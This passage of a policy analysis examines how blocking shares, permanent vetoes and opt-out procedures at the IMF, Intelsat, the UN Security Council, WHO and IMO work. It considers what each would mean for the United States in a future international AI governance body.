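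These figures also depend heavily on the assumption that every member votes independently and is as likely to vote yes as no. Petróczy gives an example in which one member has 20 percent of the votes and 200 small members divide the rest equally. Under a simple majority, the Banzhaf index gives the large member about 98 percent of the power, because the small members' votes usually split nearly evenly and the large member then decides. The Shapley–Shubik index, which averages over every order in which members could join a coalition, gives it about 25 percent. Petróczy prefers Banzhaf for bodies with a few very large members and many small ones, citing earlier work which found that Shapley–Shubik underrates the largest member.

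Neither number is likely to reassure an American critic, because the small members might all vote together. If they vote against a member with 20 percent of the votes, it loses every simple-majority decision. A member with a blocking share could still stop a decision that all the others supported.

### How a blocking share erodes

The American share of IMF votes has roughly halved since 1945, when it was about a third. Quota changes and treaty amendments then needed 80 percent of the votes, so the United States had far more than it needed to block them. In 1969 members raised the threshold to 85 percent for general quota changes and for creating SDRs. Most of the pressure for this came from the six countries of the European Community, which together had just over 15 percent and wanted a joint veto. An 85 percent threshold for treaty amendments took effect in 1978, as the American share slipped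 to about 20 percent. The World Bank made the same change to its amendment rule in 1989, as the American share there fell below 20 percent.

The United States deliberately let its share fall so that new countries could join and its own financial commitment could shrink, while it protected its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Raising the threshold allowed it to keep the veto with a smaller share.

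Raising the threshold may not preserve the US veto again. Boston University's *A Challenging Imperative* reports that if members redistributed all quotas strictly by the current formula, the United States would fall to 13.99 percent of the votes and lose its veto, while China would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. If members then raised the threshold to 87 percent, any member with more than 13 percent of the votes could block a decision, so China would gain a veto too. Only a threshold between about 86.0 and 86.2 percent would give the United States a veto without also giving China one.

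At 13.99 percent, the United States could still block a decision with one dependable ally that had slightly more than 1 percent of the votes. The practical loss might be small while its alliances held. But a senator who had been promised that nobody could outvote the United States would have to accept that it could block a decision only if an ally such as Canada or Australia agreed.

Strict use of the formula is not under consideration. *A Challenging Imperative* calls the loss of the American veto a non-starter in the current negotiations and expects resistance to so large a gain for China. Strict use would also reduce the shares of many poor countries. Members normally apply the formula only to newly created quotas. More importantly, any change in quotas needs 85 percent of the vote, so the United States can block a change that would end its veto. If its share fell below 15 percent, it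 would lose that protection and could not raise the threshold again without the other members' consent.

As a result, voting shares have lagged well behind countries' shares of the world economy. China produced 17.7 percent of world output in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, nearly three times its share of the votes. Partly for that reason, it set up a development bank of its own. China holds 26.4 percent of the votes in that bank, and the largest decisions need 75 percent, so China too can block them alone.

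### What Congress has to approve

The president doesn't fully control the American vote at the IMF. A 1945 law bars the government from agreeing to a change in the American quota or accepting an amendment to the IMF's treaty unless Congress authorises it. Congress can therefore block a decision that needs an 85 percent majority by not acting on it, even if the president supports it.

This happened to the IMF's 2010 reforms, in which members agreed to double the quotas, shift shares towards emerging economies, and elect the whole Executive Board. The United States would keep more than 16 percent of the votes. The quota increase needed only the consent of members holding 70 percent of the quotas, which the others could supply without the United States, though the members had tied it to the Board change, a treaty amendment that needed 85 percent of the votes. The Obama administration wanted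 the package, but Congress held it up until December 2015. The reforms took effect in January 2016, after what Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, describe as a five-year struggle between the two branches.

The next increase is now stalled at the same stage. In December 2023 the IMF's governors completed the 16th general review of quotas by proposing to raise every quota by 50 percent, barely changing members' shares. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of the quotas have consented. By October 2024, 42 members with 36.65 percent had consented. A year later, 132 members with 72.78 percent had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States was not among them, and the other members cannot reach 85 percent without its 17.42 percent.

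The Trump administration supports the increase and asked Congress to approve it. In 2026, House appropriators left the approval language out of their spending bill, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in mid-October that the administration was still working to secure approval. By then, the IMF had moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026. Its Executive Board can extend such deadlines by a simple majority, so the United States can hold up the increase but can't make the offer lapse by itself.

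The 85 percent condition protects the United States from the effects of its own delays. If the other members could have raised their quotas by half without waiting for the United States, the American share of the quotas would have fallen from 17.42 to about 12.3 percent while Congress was still deciding. In an AI body that gave votes in proportion to money actually paid in and had no such condition, the United States could lose its veto because of a dispute in Congress over an unrelated spending bill.

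The delay has also stalled any larger rearrangement of the shares. The 17th review, which should consider how to divide them, can't conclude until Congress approves the 16th, according to *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and World Bank. Members had planned to produce options for shifting the shares by June 2025, but in April 2026 they produced only a list of principles. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026) call for shares that better reflect the world economy, but also for no member's share to change excessively in a single review. Members have agreed to develop a new formula, and Bessent wants any future shift to be based on one. A sudden fall to 13.99 percent looks very unlikely.

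The IMF can tolerate this deadlock because members lend it extra money while they wait, and its staff judged in late 2025 that its resources were adequate. An AI body might not be able to wait as long, because AI changes quickly. Congress took five years to approve the 2010 reforms, and ChatGPT was released less than five years before December 2026.

### Intelsat and the shrinking American majority

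The closest precedent for a strategic technology is Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025) tells Intelsat's history and argues for modelling an international AI project on it.

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone, but it wanted other countries to take part, partly to win friends in the contest with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to develop a global system with foreign partners. Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

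Each member's votes were based on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with about 60 percent of the votes. Its share would fall as others joined, but the agreement limited newcomers to a total of 17 percent, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. The agreement itself guaranteed the blocking share, unlike at the IMF.

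With more than half the votes, the United States could also have passed everything alone, so the partners agreed that fourteen kinds of important decision would need the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so a united Europe could block these decisions. On some of them, including the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not reached agreement after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of its three non-European partners, even if all of Europe objected.

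The rule let Europe force two months of negotiation but not stop the project for good, and the Americans could not act without persuading somebody else. It is hard to say how much the rule mattered in practice, because the members took most decisions unanimously, and they may have agreed because everyone knew how a vote would end.

To get these terms, the United States had to promise to renegotiate them. Its negotiators expected their position to weaken as their technological lead shrank, and they accepted that in return for control over the early choices. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and took the management away from COMSAT.

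A 40 percent share was still enough to deny the new governing board the two thirds of the votes it needed for decisions of substance. But the agreement also let all but three of the governors pass a decision whatever their share of the votes, so the United States could no longer block alone if nearly everybody else was united. The formula *w* > 1 − *q* therefore holds only if the treaty has no other way to reach a decision, a condition that a negotiator could easily overlook.

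Whether Washington would make the same trade over AI depends on how it expects its lead to develop. A government that thinks its lead will fade should want favourable rules early and might agree to a later review to get them. One that expects AI to widen its lead has little reason to promise a renegotiation. Forethought also notes that the United States depends on foreign suppliers for AI, especially for chip manufacturing in Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, which gives allies more to bargain with than they had in 1964.

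### What would an AI body count?

An AI body could weight votes by money, compute, population, or some mixture. The choice determines which members start with enough votes to block a decision alone. The table below uses rounded figures from 2024 and 2025 and treats each country as a separate member.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | Who could block alone at 85%? | At 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
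| AI compute | 75% | 15% | United States | United States |
| Economic output | 26% | 18% | Both | United States, barely |
| Contributions on the UN's scale | 22% | 20% | Both | Nobody |
| Population | 4% | 17% | China and India | Nobody |

Weighting votes by compute could give the United States too much voting power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 where the world's AI supercomputers were located, though its data covered only a fraction of them. If those estimates are roughly right, the United States could pass a decision that required 70 percent of the vote without any other country's support. Few countries would join on those terms without a cap on the US share or a requirement, like Intelsat's, that some partners also vote in favour.

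Compute is also hard to count. Private companies own most of it, and an American company's data centre in the Gulf could count for its host country or for the United States. Governments would have to disclose capacity they might prefer to hide. Worse, a body meant to restrain the race for compute would give members more votes for building more of it.

Financial contributions are easier to verify, and countries that pay for an organisation commonly expect a say in it. Basing votes on contributions favours rich countries, especially those willing to pay. China could try to buy a blocking share by offering more, unless the treaty limited contributions. The UN bases its members' contributions mainly on national income, with discounts for poorer countries, and China's share is already within two percentage points of the United States' share.

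Population is the simplest basis for voting weight to measure and the hardest to manipulate. It favours India and China, and the United States, with 343 million people, could not block anything without a large coalition. No American government is likely to accept population as the sole basis, though a small population component could serve the same purpose as basic votes at the IMF.

Negotiators could combine measures to aim for a particular result. If votes were weighted half by compute, a quarter by economic output and a quarter by population, the United States would have about 45 percent of the votes and China about 16. With a threshold of 85 percent, either country could block a decision alone. At 80 percent only the United States could, so China would presumably refuse to join.

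## What does a permanent-member veto secure?

Unlike a blocking share, a permanent-member veto can't erode, because the treaty names the states that hold it. The best-known example is in the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members can order sanctions or authorise war. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

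### How Article 27 works

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, each Security Council member has one vote. Any nine votes are enough to decide a procedural matter, such as what goes on the agenda, and permanent members cannot veto the decision. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

Read literally, that phrase requires all five permanent members to vote yes. But since 1946 the Council has let a decision pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Absence doesn't block a decision either, so the veto, like consensus, protects only a state that attends and objects. In June 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting it over who should hold China's seat.

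The nine-vote requirement also lets any seven members block a decision by withholding their support, so the United States often does not need its veto. In March 2026, Russia proposed a text on the Iran war. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) described the American vote as a veto, but the text had only four votes in favour and would have failed anyway. The table shows how the rule worked in seven recent votes.

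| Date | Draft | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | American text on ending the war in Ukraine | 10 | Passed; Britain and France abstained |
| September 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14 | American veto |
| March 2026 | Russian text on the Iran war | 4 | Failed; fewer than nine votes |
| April 2026 | Reopening the Strait of Hormuz | 11 | Russian and Chinese veto |
| September 2026 | Monitoring of sanctions on Iran | 11 | Russian and Chinese veto |
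| October 2026 | American text on Western Sahara | 11 | Russian veto |
| October 2026 | Russian text on Western Sahara | 3 | Failed; fewer than nine votes |

The UN Charter has no full list of procedural matters. In 1945 the great powers declared that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a matter is procedural. An AI treaty would need a clearer line between procedural and substantive matters. If opening an inspection counted as procedural, no state could veto it, and a government might face an inspection of its laboratories that it had expected to be able to block.

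Article 108 of the UN Charter protects the veto. An amendment to the Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members. Other countries therefore can't take away the American veto unless the United States ratifies the change, which would normally require the Senate's consent. The veto also doesn't depend on how much the United States pays. A state that falls two years behind on its UN dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but it keeps its vote in the Security Council.

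Permanent members sometimes ratify changes they opposed. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members ratified the amendment within two years. The amendment left their vetoes intact, which no doubt made it easier to accept.

### The bargain at San Francisco

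The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a veto but disagreed about its scope. In 1944 the Soviet Union wanted it to cover everything, including disputes in which the vetoing state was involved. The United States offered a compromise, which Stalin and Churchill accepted at Yalta in February 1945. Under it, the permanent members could veto matters of substance, but a state involved in a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully. A permanent member involved in a dispute could still veto sanctions or the use of force.

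The smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. Some argued that it violated the equality of sovereign states, and others that a fixed list of permanent members would prevent the UN from adapting as power shifted, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation in New York. Australia proposed removing the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a Texas senator in the American delegation, told the objectors they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft.

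The great powers argued that nobody could expect them to accept a duty to act in matters as serious as war if they had not supported the decision. The United States had particular reasons to agree. The Council might call on American troops, and the Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations, would have to approve the Charter. Cordell Hull, secretary of state until late 1944, later wrote that his government would not have stayed in the organisation for a day without a veto.

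The United States expected to win most votes in the UN, and for a long time it did, while the Soviet Union was soon in the minority, as it had expected. The United States cast no veto until March 1970. By then decolonisation had brought dozens of new members into the UN, and the pro-Western majority had gone. Since 1970 the United States has used the veto more than any other permanent member. Before trading away its veto in a new AI body, an American government that feels sure of its majority there might consider that it could lose that majority too.

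### What the United States gets

If the American delegate votes no, the Security Council can't impose sanctions on the United States, authorise force against it or create any new legal duty for it. The veto also covers the admission of new UN members and the choice of Secretary-General. The United States used it in 1996 to deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term and in 2024 to keep Palestine from becoming a full member. An equivalent power in an AI body could cover the choice of its chief inspector.

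The United States has used its veto to block criticism of its own military actions, including the invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. The Nicaragua case is more relevant to the fear of being bound. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting Nicaraguan rebels and mining the country's harbours. The Security Council has the power to enforce the Court's judgments, but the United States vetoed two draft resolutions on the matter, in July and October of that year. Both appear in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* list of vetoes. The judgment still stood, but the vetoes blocked the only means the UN had to enforce it.

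Most often, though, the United States has used its veto to protect Israel. In June and September 2025 it vetoed draft resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that all fourteen other members supported. Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025) reported that before the September vote the American representative said the text did not condemn Hamas. A veto in an AI body could also protect an ally whose companies had broken the rules.

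### What the veto cannot stop

No country has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, but these calls are only recommendations, and the United States has kept the embargo. Support for the call fell to a 30-year low in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Support for UN vote to end US embargo on Cuba falls* (2026).

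A majority in the Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In October 2003 the United States vetoed a draft resolution against the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. Two months later the Assembly asked the Court about the barrier, and in July 2004 the Court found its route through occupied territory unlawful. The opinion was not binding and the barrier stayed up, but it gave Israel's critics legal backing that the American veto had denied them. Likewise, if the United States blocked a rule in an AI body, the Assembly could ask the Court whether existing law already required something similar.

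Other organisations can also act after a veto. In 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. But that November the Assembly recommended a register of the damage, and within six months the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, had created one in The Hague.

### Russia and China hold it too

The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives totals up to 7 April 2026. The table adds the three vetoes that Russia and China cast between them in September and October.

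| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Vetoes since 1990 | Most recent veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 158 | 44 | October 2026 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | December 1989 |
| China | 23 | 20 | September 2026 |
| France | 18 | 0 | December 1989 |

The long-run totals make the Soviet Union look more obstructive on questions of war than it was, because 51 of its vetoes only kept new members out of the UN. The figures since 1990 are a better guide. Since then, Russia and China have cast 64 vetoes between them, and the United States has cast 27. Many of the Russian and Chinese vetoes were on the same drafts, and not all of them blocked what the United States wanted. In February 2025 Russia vetoed two European amendments to the American text on Ukraine, and the text then passed as the United States had proposed it.

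In 2026, however, Russia or China stopped the United States three times. In April they vetoed a text on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Bahrain had written and the United States supported. They did so even though its backers had already removed the authority to use force that Gulf states wanted (Agence France-Presse, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). In September they blocked an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstaining (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

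The third case concerned Western Sahara, which Morocco claims and where the UN had kept a peacekeeping mission for 35 years. The United States wanted to endorse Moroccan sovereignty, close the mission in April 2027 and replace it with a political mission. Russia wanted to extend the existing mission for a year. On 30 October Russia vetoed the American draft, and then its own draft failed with only three votes in favour. The mandate ran out the next day (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Neither government had proposed this result, but it was the default because the mission needed a new decision to continue.

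Drafters can write rules under which a veto keeps an obligation in force instead of blocking it. When the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal, Western negotiators expected Russia to veto any attempt to restore them, so they arranged for the sanctions to return within 30 days of a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Russia and China said that the sanctions had not lawfully returned, but could not block them. Monitoring the sanctions required a new resolution, however, and Russia and China were able to veto it a year later. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but the panel that would report violations no longer exists. An AI body could end up in the same position, with a compute ceiling still in force and no inspectors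 to check compliance.

The counts leave out drafts that governments weaken or abandon because they expect a veto. Diplomats call this the "pocket veto", and Security Council Report notes that it is very hard to document, since most abandoned drafts leave no public record. The published totals therefore understate both the protection the veto gives the United States and its drawbacks.

Washington can sometimes act without the Security Council's approval. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because it expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a resolution authorising force. Bypassing a veto would be less useful with AI. The United States could limit its own laboratories and those of willing allies without anybody's permission, but it would need China's agreement to inspect a Chinese data centre.

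### Attempts to limit its use

The Charter sets one limit on the veto. Under a rule agreed at Yalta, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council tries to settle it peacefully. States followed the rule eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar cited by Security Council Report found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and states have almost never followed the rule since 1960. Governments can argue about what counts as a dispute, and an AI body would have the same problem whenever it considered a finding against a state with a veto.

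In 1950, with the Soviet Union blocking the Council over Korea, the United States itself led the most ambitious attempt to get around the veto, the Uniting for Peace resolution. It lets the General Assembly take up a threat to peace when the permanent members disagree. Any nine Council members can refer the matter to the Assembly, and no veto applies because the referral is procedural. The Assembly can then recommend sanctions or force by a two-thirds majority, but it can't order them.

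In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action on their attack on Egypt. The Assembly used the procedure to call for a ceasefire and create the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and the two countries withdrew. The United States was also withholding financial help while the pound was under pressure, which probably mattered more to London than the vote. In March 2022 the Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, but Russia continued the war. The Assembly has also used the procedure against US policy. It opened an emergency session on Israel's actions in Palestinian territory in 1997 and has resumed it repeatedly since the Gaza war began.

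In April 2022, two months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein had proposed and the United States co-sponsored. The Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, unless it is already discussing the subject in an emergency session. Moutawakil (2026), in *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe*, counts fifteen such debates before the one on the Western Sahara veto on 10 November 2026.

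States that cast vetoes have generally come to the debates to explain themselves, though they don't have to. There is little sign that they veto less. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list, permanent members vetoed 15 draft resolutions in the four years and seven months before the resolution, and 20 in the same length of time since. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza could account for the increase, so the debates may have prevented some vetoes, but too few to show in the totals.

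In July 2022 Russia vetoed a year's extension of aid deliveries into Syria. Four days later the Council agreed on a renewal that guaranteed the six months Russia had wanted. Denmark suggested that pressure from the elected members had helped, but the Assembly held its debate only after the agreement. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said in October 2026 that the procedure "cannot substitute for" effective action by the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

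Two voluntary pledges from 2015 also concern mass atrocities. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in such cases, and 107 states support the proposal. Another 2015 pledge, a code of conduct supported by 130 states, commits its signatories not to vote against a credible draft resolution to stop atrocities when they sit on the Council. Of the permanent members, only France supports the first pledge, and only France and Britain support the second. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so both had stopped using it long before the pledges. The other three permanent members, Russia, China and the United States, have all vetoed drafts since 2015 on wars in which investigators have alleged atrocities.

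### Who would hold a veto in an AI body?

If only the United States had a veto, it would be protected from new rules, and no other single state could block its proposals. In an organisation of close allies, the others might accept this in exchange for access to American chips and models. China would almost certainly reject it. China accepts a similar American advantage at the IMF, but an AI body might inspect its laboratories, which the IMF does not do.

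If the body is meant to restrain Chinese as well as American developers, China has to join, and it would presumably demand a veto too. Suppose the United States proposes a stricter compute ceiling and already has the required ordinary majority. The invented figures below show the chance that no other veto holder blocks the proposal, first if each independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting it, and then if China's chance is only 50 percent while the others stay at 95 percent.

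| Veto holders | All others accept with 95% chance | China accepts with 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 100% | China has no veto |
| United States and China | 95% | 50% |
| These two and three more | 81% | 43% |
| These two and eight more | 63% | 33% |

If China is hard to persuade, giving it a veto would hinder the United States far more than also giving vetoes to three friendlier states. This fits the record of the Security Council, where the number of permanent members has mattered less than which of them use their vetoes, and Britain and France have not used theirs for 37 years.

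Since 2007, every Chinese veto in the UN Security Council has come together with a Russian one, while Russia has vetoed 21 draft resolutions alone. A body that gave a veto to China but not to Russia might therefore deadlock less often than the Council. This inference is shaky, because China may abstain when it knows that Russia will block a resolution, and China has much more at stake in AI than it had in Syria.

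A wider group could include states that control part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, or states with large populations, such as India. Each would bring something the body needs, but its veto would be hard to take back, because under a clause like Article 108 every holder would have to agree to lose its own. The Security Council still has the five permanent members of 1945, and nobody knows which countries will lead in AI even ten years from now. A treaty could make the vetoes expire unless members renewed them, but the American veto would then be temporary too, and sceptical senators would surely object.

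Negotiators could also limit what the veto covers. The United States could keep a veto over new rules but not over inspections or findings. Neither China nor the United States could then block an inspection of its own data centres. If American negotiators insisted on a veto over inspections as well, China would expect the same, and either government could keep inspectors out.

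## What can a state escape by opting out?

An opt-out can give a state as much legal protection as a veto, because the state never takes on the duty. But the rule still takes effect among the other members, and their compliance can change the ports, prices and markets that the objecting state depends on.

### Deadlines and silence

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a simple opt-out procedure. Its assembly, where each member has one vote, can adopt regulations by simple majority on a few subjects, including the spread of disease across borders. Under Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, a regulation takes effect for every member except those that reject it by a deadline. According to the WHO, a late rejection has no effect. A member can also accept a regulation with stated exceptions, called reservations.

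The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that keeps different rules at home must notify ICAO of the difference within 60 days. If it doesn't, pilots and other governments will assume it follows the standard. Governments use this procedure constantly, and the United States publishes a long list of its own differences. But ICAO's rules of the air allow no exceptions over the high seas, and other countries may refuse an aircraft certified below the minimum standard.

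The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, uses tacit acceptance to amend the annexes of its main pollution treaty, MARPOL. An amendment first needs a two-thirds vote. As the IMO explains, it then counts as accepted after at least ten months, unless a third of the parties object or the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Six months after acceptance, it binds every party that did not object.

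The International Whaling Commission gives its members 90 days to object to a new rule. If any member does, the others get at least another 90 days to decide whether they still want to be bound. This second period is unusual, but it is sensible because a whaling country may accept a limit only if its competitors do.

| Procedure | Vote needed to adopt the rule | Time to act | If a state stays silent |
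|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an amended health regulation | Simple majority | 10 months | The amendment binds it |
| Notifying a difference from an aviation standard | Two thirds of ICAO's council | 60 days | Others assume that it complies |
| Objecting to a MARPOL amendment | Two thirds of the parties voting | At least 10 months | The amendment binds it |
| Objecting to a whaling rule | Three quarters of the votes cast | 90 days, then at least 90 more if anyone objects | The rule binds it |
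| Withdrawing from a treaty | None | Often six months' or a year's notice | It remains a member with all its duties |

A state may also find an opt-out hard to keep. When the Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, so the ban did not bind them. The United States then threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters, and Japan withdrew its objection. Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The United States is better placed than Japan was to resist such pressure, but its threat gave other governments an example to follow.

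### A rejection with one day to spare

The International Health Regulations require governments to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them to the WHO. In June 2024, after the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO's members adopted amendments by consensus, with the Biden administration's support. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and called for each country to name a national authority for the Regulations. They also set up a committee to help countries carry out the Regulations and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries.

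The WHO notified governments of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024 and gave them until 19 July 2025 to reject them. That was ten months, compared with 18 under the older version of the Regulations. The shorter period came partly from the United States, which in January 2022 proposed changes to thirteen articles, including the one that sets the deadlines, according to WHO's *Proposed Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022). Members adopted the shorter period later that year, but a few countries rejected it and kept the old one. They had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments, according to WHO (2024).

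The second Trump administration therefore had six months from taking office to reject amendments its predecessor had supported. It did so on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified the rejection in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) by claiming that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. That claim is wrong, because the Regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice and the amendments kept that definition. Some governments had earlier wanted to remove the word "non-binding".

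The administration's other complaints are harder to dismiss. In a joint statement with the State Department, HHS objected to vague terms, the WHO's exposure to Chinese influence, and the weight WHO directives would carry in American health policy. An American governor who ignores WHO advice breaks no law but may have to explain the choice to voters, even if the United States rejects every WHO amendment.

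In law the opt-out worked as it should, and the United States didn't need any other country's agreement to use it. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for the countries that had accepted them, mostly by saying nothing, while the earlier version still applied to the United States. Other countries lost American participation in the new arrangements but were free to go ahead without American agreement.

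### Leaving anyway

On 22 January 2026 the United States left the WHO altogether. President Trump had ordered the departure on his first day in office, six months before the government rejected the amendments, so it did not leave because it had tried an opt-out and found it inadequate. The rejection was a separate precaution because, according to HHS, the amendments would otherwise have bound the United States whether or not it left the WHO.

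The government's stated reasons for leaving the WHO had little to do with binding decisions. HHS accused the WHO of failing during the pandemic, obstructing the sharing of critical information and following an agenda set by hostile countries, even though the United States was its largest contributor. The WHO denied this and said it had shared what it knew quickly, while governments had made their own decisions. Whoever is right, an opt-out from future rules could not have settled the argument, because it doesn't make an organisation more competent or return the money a member has paid. The case is good evidence that a working opt-out may not keep the United States in a body it distrusts. It is weaker evidence about an opponent whose only worry is being outvoted, because this administration plainly had several others.

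Leaving the WHO proved more complicated than opting out. Its constitution has no general withdrawal clause, because the founders wanted every country to belong. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country had paid what it owed for the current year. No other member has this right (Think Global Health, 2026). When the Soviet Union and six of its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, the WHO merely listed them as inactive, and all had returned by 1956.

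The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, a total of $260.6 million. The WHO's director-general argued that the other members therefore need not accept the withdrawal as effective, according to Fletcher (2026) in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*. But they cannot make the United States pay. In May 2026 the WHO's assembly met without an American delegation for the first time. It also suspended American voting rights for the 2027 assembly because of the unpaid dues, although the United States had already withdrawn, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*.

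If HHS was right that the Regulations bind the United States regardless of membership, the United States gave up its vote on amendments that could still bind it when it left. It would have ten months to reject any changes the assembly adopted, but a government that has withdrawn its staff and stopped following the meetings is more likely to miss that deadline.

### Why fight a rule you could reject?

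The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would amend an annex of MARPOL to which the United States is a party. The United States could have avoided the resulting duty by objecting within ten months, but it set out to stop the amendment instead.

The framework combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions. Each year, ships above 5,000 gross tonnage would have to cut the greenhouse gas they emit per unit of fuel energy. The owner of a ship that missed its target would have to obtain credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund. The fund would reward the use of clean fuels and help poorer countries. The IMO's environment committee approved a draft in April 2025 over American opposition and planned to adopt it that October.

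In August 2025 four members of Trump's cabinet called the framework a carbon tax on Americans "levied by an unaccountable UN organization". They warned other governments that the United States would not hesitate to retaliate if it failed to stop the plan (US Department of Energy, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, 2025).

An objection would not have given the United States much protection. MARPOL requires its parties to give ships from countries not bound by a rule "no more favourable treatment" than their own, and the news service ENGINE noted that this would apply to American ships. Officials in Rotterdam or Singapore could therefore have inspected an American ship and held it to the framework. An American owner could have avoided the framework only by staying out of the ports of countries that applied it, which would put an international shipping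 line out of business.

Foreign ships carry most of America's seaborne trade, and fewer than 200 large merchant ships in international and domestic trade fly the American flag. The foreign ships would have to comply because their own governments had accepted the rule, and their owners would pass some of the cost to American importers and exporters even if the United States had opted out. The cabinet members also complained that the standard would penalise liquefied natural gas, which American companies export, but an opt-out could not have preserved foreign demand for it.

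The administration also opposes climate regulation in general and might have fought the framework even if opting out had shielded every American company. But its stated complaints were mostly about costs that opting out would not have removed.

### Turning silence into refusal

At the October 2025 meeting in London, the United States also asked members to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, under which the amendment would need written approval from two thirds of the annex's 108 parties. Suppose 40 parties accept in writing, 30 object and 38 do nothing, and the objectors have less than half of the world's tonnage. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment takes effect for 78 parties, because fewer than 36 have objected and the silent parties count as accepting. Under explicit acceptance, it fails because only 40 of the required 72 parties have accepted.

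Most members who spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, which MARPOL has used since 1973. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reported that Brazil argued explicit acceptance sometimes doesn't work and that, according to the IMO's own website, most amendments adopted that way never took effect. The American delegation replied that the framework's supporters were using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. Both positions have some merit. Tacit acceptance was a practical way to bring technical changes into force when governments never completed the paperwork, but putting a price on the fuel of nearly all the world's merchant fleet is more than a technical change.

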